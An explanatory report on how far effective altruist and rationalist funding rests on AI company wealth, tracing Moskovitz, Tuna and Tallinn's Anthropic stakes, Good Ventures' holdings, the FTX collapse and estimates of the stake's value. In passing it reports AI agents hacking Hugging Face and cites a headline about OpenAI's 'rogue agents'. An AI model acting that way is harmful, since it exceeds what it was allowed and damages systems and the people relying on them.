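# Does the funding of effective altruism and the rationalist movement depend on AI company wealth, and what follows for their independence?

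## What are these movements, and what would it mean for them to depend on AI wealth?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to help others most with a given amount of money or time. The rationalist movement grew up around the website LessWrong and is mainly concerned with better reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. Both movements are small, share many members, and rely on a few large donors. Several of those donors own shares in companies that build AI, above all in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The company was then valued at $965 billion. Organisations that study AI companies, or advise people on whether to work for them, may therefore come to depend on money whose value depends on how well those companies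 do.

### Two overlapping movements

Effective altruism began among philosophers at Oxford University. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, the name dates from 2012, when members of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and wanted a phrase for what they were doing. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours gives career advice.

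Effective altruists try to compare how much good the same money would do in different places. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, says that governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life, while insecticide-treated bednets in poor countries can save a child's life for about $5,500. A donor who values the two lives equally would do roughly 180 times as much good with the same money by buying nets. Effective altruists compare whole fields in the same way, asking how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little money it already attracts, and how much difference more money would make. That reasoning has led them mainly to global health, farmed animals, pandemics and AI. They think the stakes in AI are high because people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves, and they think the problem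 is neglected because only a few thousand researchers work on preventing that, compared with hundreds of thousands or more who work on making AI stronger.

Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that about $2 billion moved through organisations of this kind in 2025. About half went to global health, 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI and pandemics, and 10% to animal welfare. Moore made this rough split with some help from Claude.

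The rationalist movement has a different starting point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 around a long series of his essays on probability and systematic errors in human thinking. He had founded the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and the worry that a superhuman AI could end humanity has been part of the movement from the start. By 2024 MIRI had concluded that extinction was the default result of further AI development. The Center for Applied Rationality, a MIRI spin-off, runs workshops on reasoning in Berkeley, and many rationalists live nearby.

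The two movements overlap heavily in their members, their presence in the San Francisco Bay Area and their concern with AI, but many people belong to only one. Effective altruists aim to help others impartially, while rationalists aim to believe true things and act sensibly on them, which doesn't require giving anything away. An effective altruist in Berlin might donate to malaria charities every month without ever having read LessWrong.

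The recipients also differ. Much of the money goes to charities that the movements recommend but do not run, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, whose findings about bednets could not hurt an AI company. AI safety organisations are more exposed because they research, evaluate or campaign about the risks of advanced AI, and their conclusions can make a company lose money or customers. Examples include MIRI and Redwood Research. OpenAI brought in Redwood after AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

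The movements also have infrastructure, meaning organisations that run conferences, forums, training and career advice. These include the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Although they don't save lives directly, they influence which causes newcomers hear about and whether graduates come to see working at an AI company as good or harmful.

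### The funders

Good Ventures, the largest source of effective altruist funding, is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former journalist Cari Tuna. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. The foundation has no staff of its own.

Coefficient Giving finds and makes the grants. It grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said the new name was part of a plan to serve many donors. It turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join, and invited anyone looking to give over $250,000 a year to get in touch. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from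 donors other than Good Ventures, according to its annual letter. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," though Smith called it a favourite of Anthropic executives.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is far smaller. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and most of its grants go to reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. Tallinn and a panel of recommenders each estimate numerically how much good more money would do at each applicant, and the sums in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* are based on these estimates. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* offered between $20 million and $40 million in total.

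GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, looks for the most cost-effective programmes in global health and directs donations to them. Karnofsky later co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell raised $616 million in the year to January 2026, 16% of it from Coefficient Giving.

Small donors are numerous but give a small share of the money. Moore's rough count is 86,000 donors across the organisations surveyed, though it may include some people twice. Of the 35,098 donors GiveWell could sort by how much they gave, about 33,000 gave less than $10,000 each. Their gifts totalled about $32 million, under 7% of the money that came in through GiveWell. Thirty-nine donors gave $1 million or more each, for a total of $360 million.

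### What counts as AI money

"AI company wealth" means wealth derived from equity in companies that build advanced AI, and it matters who holds that equity.

Founders and staff hold shares in the company where they work. They know it from the inside, many believe in what it is doing, and their colleagues may be the people a grantee would have to criticise. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofit that might review the company's safety claims, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's own main funder, which gives some idea of how small this world is.)

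Outside investors in Anthropic, such as Tallinn, also gain when its share price rises, but they do not work there and need not share its outlook. Tallinn's stated grant priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, several of which would probably cost Anthropic shareholders money.

Grants from AI companies are not strictly equity wealth, since the companies pay them from their own cash. They still matter here because the company under scrutiny is the direct donor. Organisations differ on whether to accept such money. Epoch AI, which tracks what AI systems can do, accepts money from large AI companies, while METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes none from the companies or their executives.

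A foundation can also own the shares. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI's business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* put that stake at roughly $130 billion, most of it on paper. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits watching the company, asked whether the organisation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", referring to OpenAI's chief executive. Money in such a foundation is already committed to charity, so there is less worry that the donor will keep it. The greater worry is that the amount the foundation can give will rise and fall with the value of the company it may need to criticise.

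Two arrangements can delay the flow of money from newly rich donors to working charities. The first is the lock-up, a period after a stock market listing, commonly about six months, during which insiders may not sell most of their shares. Before a listing, staff can usually sell only when the company arranges it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The second is the donor-advised fund, an account at a charity. Donors give to it irrevocably, get an immediate tax deduction, and recommend grants from it later. The money can stay there for years, and if it is still held as shares, its value changes with the company's. A donor can therefore fulfil a pledge in full before any working charity receives money.

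Moskovitz's fortune is a borderline case. It comes from Facebook, now Meta, and later from the software company Asana (*Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, Fortune, 2025). Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising, which brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). But it is also trying to become a leading AI developer. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Meta had just launched Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, and planned capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year.

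Whether Moskovitz's Facebook money counts as AI wealth depends partly on when he sold his shares. The cash from shares he sold years ago has little or nothing to do with the AI boom, but the value of any Meta shares that the couple or their foundation still hold now depends partly on what investors think of Meta's AI. A narrow count of AI wealth excludes Meta and a broad one includes it, so the two counts could differ greatly for Good Ventures, and therefore for effective altruism as a whole.

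### Testing for dependence

Funding dependence is the degree to which an organisation would have to shrink or close if one source of money ended and could not be replaced. The simplest measure is the source's share of income. GiveWell applies a version of this measure to itself by limiting any single donor to 20% of its operating costs in a year. If an unrestricted gift exceeds the cap, GiveWell either grants out the excess or saves some of it for a later year's costs.

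A donor's share of income is a poor guide to dependence unless we also know whether others would replace the money. Coefficient Giving has historically been the largest single donor to the programmes GiveWell recommends, and it gave $100 million in 2025. Giving from everyone else rose by about $210 million that year, so GiveWell could probably have absorbed the loss of Coefficient Giving's money.

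An AI safety group would have a harder time. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving spent $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and that the next largest funder, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, spent $60 million. Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and Berger said of Redwood that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". New funders are arriving, and the bulletin expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million for AI safety in 2026. But a group that replaced Coefficient's money with that would have closer ties to an AI company.

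Measuring exposure to one company's share price can reveal a risk that both of these measures can miss. Suppose an organisation with an income of $10 million gets $3 million from each of three donors. No donor supplies more than 30%, and each might cover for another who left. But suppose all three hold their wealth in Anthropic shares. If the price halves and they cut their giving in proportion, the organisation loses $4.5 million at once, and the donors it would normally ask for help have also become poorer.

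Effective altruists have been through a loss like this before. When Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, nonprofits lost grants they had counted on and had to return some of the money they had already received. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that the parallel is limited, because nobody could claw back gifts of honestly earned equity even if the whole AI industry failed. A crash in Anthropic's share price would therefore threaten only future grants.

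### Testing for independence

Independence is an organisation's ability to choose priorities and publish conclusions that would harm its donors' interests. Funding figures alone can't show whether an organisation has it. An organisation funded entirely by one donor may still be independent if the donor wants honest answers and will fund work that produces unwelcome ones. An organisation may also take no AI money but soften a report because its staff have friends at an AI company or hope for a grant next year.

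The test also applies only where an honest conclusion would hurt the donor's interests, such as a finding that an AI company's model is unsafe, support for a law that would slow the company down, or advice to graduates not to work there. GiveWell can publish a hundred estimates of the cost of saving a life without affecting an AI company's share price, so its candour about malaria is weak evidence of how it would behave under pressure from an AI donor. Even where the test applies, silence is hard to interpret. An organisation that never criticises Anthropic may be afraid to, or it may have looked carefully and found less to criticise than at other companies.

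## How did the movements' main donors come to own shares in AI companies?

Dustin Moskovitz had made a fortune from Facebook and Jaan Tallinn from Skype before they invested in Anthropic, and both had already funded work on the dangers of AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, a third investor with ties to effective altruism, put far more into Anthropic than its whole first round had raised. His company FTX went bankrupt within the year.

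### Money from Facebook and Skype

Moskovitz launched Facebook in 2004 with his roommate, Mark Zuckerberg, and started Asana in 2008. In 2010 he and Cari Tuna signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth. They set up a foundation, Good Ventures, the following year. Fortune reported that by November 2025 they had put about $10 billion into the foundation and had roughly as much left.

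Tallinn came to AI through the rationalists. He told Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts a podcast, that he discovered Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008, while he was still at Skype, and eventually emailed Yudkowsky. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, the two men talked for four hours in March 2009, and Tallinn, until then a sceptic, changed his mind. He later gave money to MIRI and to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied threats to human survival.

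He also began buying shares in AI companies. He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, a British AI lab founded in 2010 that Google bought in 2014. One of the rationalists' main donors therefore had a stake in an AI company about a decade before people began discussing Anthropic money. Semafor reported that he had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups. Fortune (2020) also called him an early backer of OpenAI, but according to Semafor's more detailed account, he offered to pay for safety research there and ended up putting in no money.

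Cryptocurrency later became important to his giving. In 2020 Tallinn made a five-year pledge tied to the price of ether, one of the largest cryptocurrencies. For 2024 he pledged at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. That price was $2,100, so the minimum was $42 million. Tallinn reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he gave $51 million. If ether had fallen to $1,000, the minimum would have been $20 million. The organisations he supports were therefore already exposed to the price of a volatile asset, and he was unusually open about how his giving depended on it.

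### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving's name until 2025) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than two years old. The grant bought no shares. In return, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work.

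Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says that the money mattered less than a close relationship with OpenAI, one of the few organisations trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world. Open Philanthropy thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted that description. It argued that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing the risks. It also thought that having a person inside OpenAI could make safety research more respectable among AI researchers. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and press for work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

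Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties at the end of the page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing this, but disclosure did not remove the problem. Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI as a leading lab "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and two of its advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI. It did not say whether they stood aside from that judgement. It also counted the informal relationships between the two staffs in the grant's favour, because they would make communication easier. That was probably true, but people with a conflict of interest tend to see the relationships behind it as helpful.

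The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman objected at the time in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum was not meaningful to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously approval, because a funder known for worrying about AI would now visibly support a company building it. Open Philanthropy had said openly that it was paying for influence. That does not answer Hoffman's point about what OpenAI gained, though the influence could have been worth having even if he was right.

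In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who seems to have known the people involved remembered Sam Altman's attitude as closer to "we'd love to have you. no worries if not" than to selling a seat. The discussion also includes a warning that it is very hard to show what any one director changed. Karnofsky served on the board until 2021. Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organization became more of a business.

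Open Philanthropy did see the danger of dependence, but its concern was that grantees would depend on it. In a footnote to the grant page, it explained why it hesitated to supply too much of any organisation's budget. Such a grantee may become accountable mainly to its funder, which must then either give guidance that nobody else balances or leave the grantee with almost no accountability. OpenAI had enough other income to avoid this, but Open Philanthropy added that the same was "less true of other grantees in this space", meaning the small AI safety groups.

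Four years after the grant, Dario and Daniela Amodei were running their own company, Anthropic, and Moskovitz was one of its first investors. The grant itself created no AI wealth for anyone in effective altruism.

### Anthropic's first round

Anthropic began in early 2021. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and Daniela Amodei its vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). People familiar with the split told Semafor that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety.

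Some of the founders had been interested in effective giving for years. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, recalled that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they shared a car to a fellowship event and spent the ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its Series A, a young company's first large sale of shares. Tallinn led the round. The other named investors were Moskovitz, James McClave, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Amodei said the company expected to focus on research in the near term.

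Tallinn had met Amodei through MIRI, and he got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. He told Semafor in 2023 that his general reason for investing in companies that frightened him was "to displace money that doesn't care". When Hsu asked him about the same apparent contradiction in another interview, Tallinn said that investing gave him a voice in the company, and that he always stayed a small investor to avoid speeding it up.

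The displacement argument's weak point is its assumption that the company would have raised the money anyway. If another investor was ready to buy the same shares on the same terms, Tallinn's purchase changed only who owned them. Otherwise, his money helped a new AI company start sooner and grow faster. This second possibility is harder to dismiss for a first round that he led than for a small stake in a company that already had plenty of cash. Tallinn himself told Semafor that he had been glad there would be a lab focused on safety but had also thought "this is proliferation", because another competitor could speed up the race.

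Moskovitz explained the investment in November 2026, when Anthropic listed on the stock market. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he said in a statement to The New York Times, whose report Matrice Jacobine (2026) quotes at length in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The statement is consistent with what Open Philanthropy had written about OpenAI in 2017. But he made it more than five years after buying the shares, when they were worth billions of dollars and he had good reason to explain himself, so it is weaker evidence of his thinking in 2021 than a statement from that time would be.

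Moskovitz became an observer on Anthropic's board, who attends meetings but cannot vote. Tallinn, the lead investor, told Hsu in April 2026 that he had turned down a seat because he saw it as a conflict of interest that would interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute, the campaigning group he co-founded. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that gives away Moskovitz's money. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was by then married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

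Tallinn wanted his shares to give him a voice at Anthropic. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest experiments for six months, and Anthropic didn't sign it. Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders, said it has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn was disappointed and told Semafor that "Plan A failed," though he still thought Anthropic was far more careful than its rivals.

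By April 2026 he was warmer toward Anthropic. He praised it for holding back the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time, and called that the first serious exception to his view that AI companies would never restrain themselves. But he claimed no direct part in the decision. He said that each stakeholder had less say as the company grew, that events moved too fast to follow from outside San Francisco, and that he could not make a company do something it didn't want to do. Anthropic also raised more than $80 billion in its listing, about 650 times as much as his $124 million round.

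### FTX, the Future Fund and the clawbacks

Anthropic raised $580 million in its second funding round, in 2022. Bankman-Fried led the round, and according to Anthropic, the other investors included his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, as well as Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Fortune (2025) reported that FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic. If all of that went into this round, FTX supplied about 86% of it.

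Bankman-Fried was also giving money away, mainly through the FTX Future Fund. The sums were large for a small movement, and the mood changed within months. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects some of what people wrote in spring 2022. In April, one writer warned that "the vultures are coming", because people were boasting that they had only pretended to care about a cause to get a grant, and new online groups were sharing ways to game applications. The Atlas Fellowship was offering unconditional scholarships of $50,000. Others worried that free spending would look bad, cloud people's judgement or attract grift. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote about the new funding situation in May.

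The argument was still going on when FTX collapsed in November. Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, customers could not get their deposits back, and the Future Fund could not pay the grants it had promised. Organisations that had planned around those grants had to find the money elsewhere or do without it.

Some who had already received their money had a different problem. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate collects what the company still owns and shares it among the people the company owes. The estate can sometimes also demand back money the company paid out before it failed, especially if the payments were gifts and the company was already insolvent. Lawyers call this a clawback, and it can happen even if the recipient did nothing wrong. A charity that had spent its FTX grant on a year of salaries could therefore have to repay money it no longer had.

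Nobody seems to have published a full account of how much charities lost or returned. The best estimate in the forum discussion is from a commenter who thought the Future Fund had awarded only about $150 million to $200 million in all, some of it to bioscience firms with no clear link to effective altruism. The commenter said the estate could have clawed back much of this money, particularly the unspent part, but did not know how often it had. Some organisations returned money voluntarily, and the commenter gave the example of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academic research on threats to human survival. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, paid money back in a settlement, and LessWrong's parent organisation also settled.

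If those figures are about right, FTX invested roughly three times as much in Anthropic as the Future Fund awarded in total. The Anthropic shares also did much better than the rest of Bankman-Fried's holdings. FTX's estate sold them in 2024 and used the proceeds to repay FTX's customers. Fortune reported a price of $884 million, which was $384 million more than FTX had paid, though the $884 million probably leaves out a second, smaller sale. FTX's customers therefore gained from its investment in AI while charities were returning grants. But the customers missed most of the later rise in Anthropic's value, which was $1.5 trillion when the company listed in November 2026.

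### What happens when one fortune fails

A charity can rely on a promised grant only if the donor stays solvent. One commenter on the forum post argued that if effective altruists had listened to the case for investing money and spending it later, much of the FTX money might have been put aside, and things could have gone quite differently. Another replied that unspent money was what the estate could most easily take back. Both have a point. Savings protect a charity when a donor stops giving, unless the savings themselves came from a donor who failed.

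The effect on people's candour is harder to measure, but there is at least one first-hand account. The first of those two commenters had talked to Bankman-Fried and admitted feeling reluctant to insult him even after the crash, in case he one day regained his influence. A donor whose shares are still going up presumably has a stronger effect than a bankrupt one. But this is one person's recollection, and the same person also described doing the opposite and being reckless.

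In 2022, effective altruism lost one of its largest donors to fraud. The fortune of its remaining large donor, Dustin Moskovitz, funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants and depended heavily on Meta's share price. Meta's shares fell 64% that year before recovering, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a partly machine-written reference page.

It is unclear how much that fall affected grantees, because outsiders do not know how many Meta shares Moskovitz and the foundation owned at the time. In May 2025 Bloomberg stopped counting Meta shares in its estimate of his wealth because recent filings no longer confirmed what he held, and the estimate dropped by about $18 billion. A foundation that had already sold most of its Meta shares would have lost little in the crash, while one that held nothing else and gave a fixed fraction of its wealth each year would have cut its grants by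 almost two thirds. The later recovery would help that second foundation, but not a charity that had already laid off its staff.

Equity in Anthropic is a much sounder basis for giving than FTX money was. Anthropic has paying customers, and in August 2026 a news briefing published with The Information's *Anthropic’s ‘First Lady’ Took a Winding Road to the Top* reported that the company was profitable and that its second-quarter revenue had grown fourteenfold. Jeff Kaufman pointed out that charities could also keep gifts funded by its equity if the company failed.

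But a company's share price can fall even when its revenue is high. Meta had enormous advertising income throughout 2022, and its shareholders still lost most of their money on paper, without any fraud. That makes Meta a better guide than FTX to what could go wrong with Anthropic wealth. The same percentage fall would take Anthropic from $1.5 trillion, its value at listing, to $540 billion. It would still be one of the most valuable companies in the world, but a donor with all their money in its shares would have 36% as much to give.

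Donors can reduce this risk by selling early and either donating the cash or investing it elsewhere. But Pollard reported that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Others may not want to sell. When Anthropic let staff sell in February 2026, buyers struggled to find employees willing to part with their shares, according to Transformer, because many thought the company was worth more than its price. That belief gives employees a reason to keep their shares, which exposes the charities they plan to support to a risk those charities did not choose.

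### Where the Moskovitz and Tuna stake went

In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told The New York Times in November 2026, when Anthropic was about to go public, that they did this so they would not personally profit from selling the shares on the stock market. He declined to name the nonprofit.

The transfer had been public for a year by then, though it was described slightly differently. Fortune wrote in November 2025 that the couple had moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle "to reinvest its returns". Longterm Wiki dates the transfer to that month, probably because the news came out then, but the spokesman's date is more reliable. The stake was worth billions by the time of the listing.

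The two descriptions are compatible. Moskovitz and Tuna can no longer get richer from Anthropic's success through these shares, which removes the most direct conflict between their own money and the AI safety work they fund. If the nonprofit has kept the shares, a higher price would give it more to spend, and the couple would have more money to direct if they help choose its grants. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly said that the gift dealt with the couple's personal conflict of interest but might have created a new one for whoever received the shares.

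This is hard to judge because Levine refused to name the recipient. If the nonprofit sold the shares and bought a broad mix of investments, a fall in Anthropic's share price would have little effect on its grantees. If it still holds them, a grantee that publishes something damaging about Anthropic is hurting its own funder, perhaps without knowing it.

In the same statement to The New York Times, Moskovitz criticised the company, saying that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". He said this while Anthropic was selling its shares to the public, when a shareholder trying to protect the value of his stake would have kept quiet.

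## How much of effective altruism's present funding comes from AI wealth?

Most of the money that effective altruist charities have received so far came from Facebook, and very little came from selling shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. AI seems to account for more of the wealth behind future grants, since Anthropic shares may now make up 30% to 60% of what Moskovitz and Tuna have set aside for charity. The range is wide partly because the couple have not named the nonprofit that received the shares.

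### What Coefficient Giving pays out

Many of the movement's largest grants pass through Coefficient Giving. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the year before. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of that, more than double their 2024 total. That leaves roughly $800 million, or four fifths, from Good Ventures. Moore's rough estimate of the whole movement's funding in 2025 was $2 billion. If that estimate includes all of Coefficient Giving's grants, the couple behind Good Ventures supplied about 40% of the movement's funding that year.

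Coefficient Giving expects to give about $2 billion in 2026. Roughly half of that is a $1 billion commitment to the charities GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. It had first promised those charities $175 million and called the increase a "one-off surge". Without the increase, the total would be nearer $1.2 billion, so its regular grantmaking is growing much more slowly than the doubled total suggests.

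Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014, and TNW reports that the money came overwhelmingly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune. The publicly named outside donors made their money in several industries. Fortune named the Gates Foundation and Lucy Southworth as backers of a $100 million fund against lead poisoning, and Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, as a partner in a $120 million fund for economic growth. Anna McKelvey, whose husband co-founded the payments company Square, also joined the work on lead, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising*. Southworth is married to Google co-founder Larry Page, so a strict count might include her gift as AI wealth. But even if all the outside money had come from AI fortunes, it would have made up only about a fifth of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

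### What Good Ventures owns

American private foundations have to publish their tax returns, so outsiders can check part of this. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page of figures from those returns, lists the foundation's total assets as $7.94 billion in June 2024, up from $3.34 billion four years earlier. The foundation paid out $377 million for charitable purposes in the year to June 2024.

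The returns also indicate that Meta shares were only a small part of the foundation's portfolio by the time of the 2022 crash. After allowing for gifts received and money spent, the foundation's investments lost about $200 million in the year to June 2022, or roughly 5% of what it held at the start, while Meta's shares lost more than half their value. The couple may have held many more Meta shares personally.

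They seem to have given away a large block of those shares soon afterwards. In the year to June 2023, the foundation received $1.91 billion in gifts and sold listed shares for $2.01 billion. The shares it sold had originally cost $235 million, yet its accounts show a gain of just $7 million on everything it sold. The gain for tax is much larger because a foundation must calculate it from the price the donor originally paid, whereas its accounts record donated shares at their market price on the day it receives them. The difference suggests that the foundation received shares that had cost the donors far less than their market price and sold them almost at once. The return does not identify the stock, but Meta is the obvious candidate because one of the donors co-founded Facebook.

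The foundation did have to name the shares it kept. In Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, which covers the same year, neither Meta nor Anthropic is on the list. The five largest holdings were:

- Microsoft, $281 million
- Nvidia, $278 million
- the chipmaker TSMC, $226 million
- Google's parent company Alphabet, $193 million
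- ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, $135 million

Together these holdings were worth $1.1 billion, which was 46% of the shares the foundation held directly and 19% of its total assets. Of these companies, only Microsoft and Alphabet build advanced AI, and they made up about 8% of its assets. If only companies that build advanced AI are counted, the foundation had little AI company wealth in 2023, but it had invested heavily in the companies that supply the AI industry.

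That bet probably paid off quickly. The foundation's investments gained about $1.7 billion in the year to June 2024, more than four times what it spent on charity. Nvidia's share price nearly tripled over those twelve months, so if the foundation kept its Nvidia shares throughout, they alone gained over $500 million, about a third of the total. The AI boom was therefore probably making effective altruism's largest funder richer before the foundation could have received any of the couple's Anthropic shares.

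The foundation's returns show about $1.6 billion in charitable payments from 2013 to June 2024. Fortune reported in November 2025 that the couple had donated more than $4 billion in total, over $600 million of it in 2025, so the returns cover only about half of what they had given by the end of 2024. Some of the difference may be timing, because the foundation often pays in instalments. For example, it paid a $5.5 million grant to the forecasting company Metaculus in two halves, just over seven months apart. But the gap is too large for timing to explain much of it, and the rest probably went through other entities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Coefficient Giving itself is a limited liability company with several affiliated nonprofits.

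### How much the Anthropic stake is worth

In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares, which press reports valued at $500 million, to a nonprofit. Anthropic was worth about $61.5 billion in March 2025, which would make the stake about 0.8% of the company. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it was worth $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. If the nonprofit sold nothing and the stake grew in line with the company, the stake was worth $12.2 billion at the listing.

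It can't have grown quite that fast. Each time a company issues new shares, its existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of it, which investors call dilution. Anthropic raised money several times between March 2025 and November 2026, and it also pays its staff partly in shares. The listing alone raised more than $80 billion, enough to shrink every earlier holding by about 5%. A total dilution of 15% to 30% over the whole period seems a fair guess. The estimate is then:

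*stake today = $500 million × (value now ÷ $61.5 billion) × (1 − dilution)*

| Anthropic's value | No dilution | 15% dilution | 30% dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (June 2026) | $7.8 billion | $6.7 billion | $5.5 billion |
| $1.5 trillion (November 2026) | $12.2 billion | $10.4 billion | $8.5 billion |

The date of the $500 million valuation affects the estimate even more than dilution does. Fortune published the figure in November 2025 without saying when the stake was valued. Anthropic was worth $183 billion that autumn, three times its March value. If the $500 million was an autumn price, the shares were worth only $4.1 billion at the listing, before accounting for dilution. The couple's spokesman has said only that the stake was worth billions, which is consistent with both this figure and every figure in the table.

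### Whether Anthropic is most of the portfolio

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), published what he called an audit of the company's finances. He wrote that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, and that they had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He concluded that the model tester METR needed Anthropic to survive, because METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did.

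Bass's figure of $7.7 billion is close to the undiluted estimate for June 2026, when Fortune put Anthropic's value at $965 billion, so Bass probably scaled up the $500 million without accounting for dilution. Even that figure is slightly less than the $7.94 billion in assets the foundation reported in June 2024. If the shares were in addition to those assets, they would make up 49% of the total.

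The listing price helps his case. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, the shares would be 52% to 61% of the combined total, depending on dilution. But the foundation's other assets have probably grown since June 2024, and if they are now worth $10 billion, the range falls to 46% to 55%. At the autumn 2025 starting price, the figure drops to about 29%, even before dilution. Anthropic is very likely the couple's largest single charitable asset if the nonprofit has kept the shares, but whether it is a majority depends on the share price, the dilution and the value of the foundation's other assets.

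All of these calculations depend on Good Ventures holding the shares. Bass states as fact that it does, but the couple's spokesman has declined to name the nonprofit, and the latest return on ProPublica's page ends in June 2024, before the transfer. The foundation's return for the year to June 2025 should settle this, because it has to list shares by name. If the shares went to a different nonprofit, Good Ventures might hold no Anthropic shares, though the couple could still help decide where the money goes.

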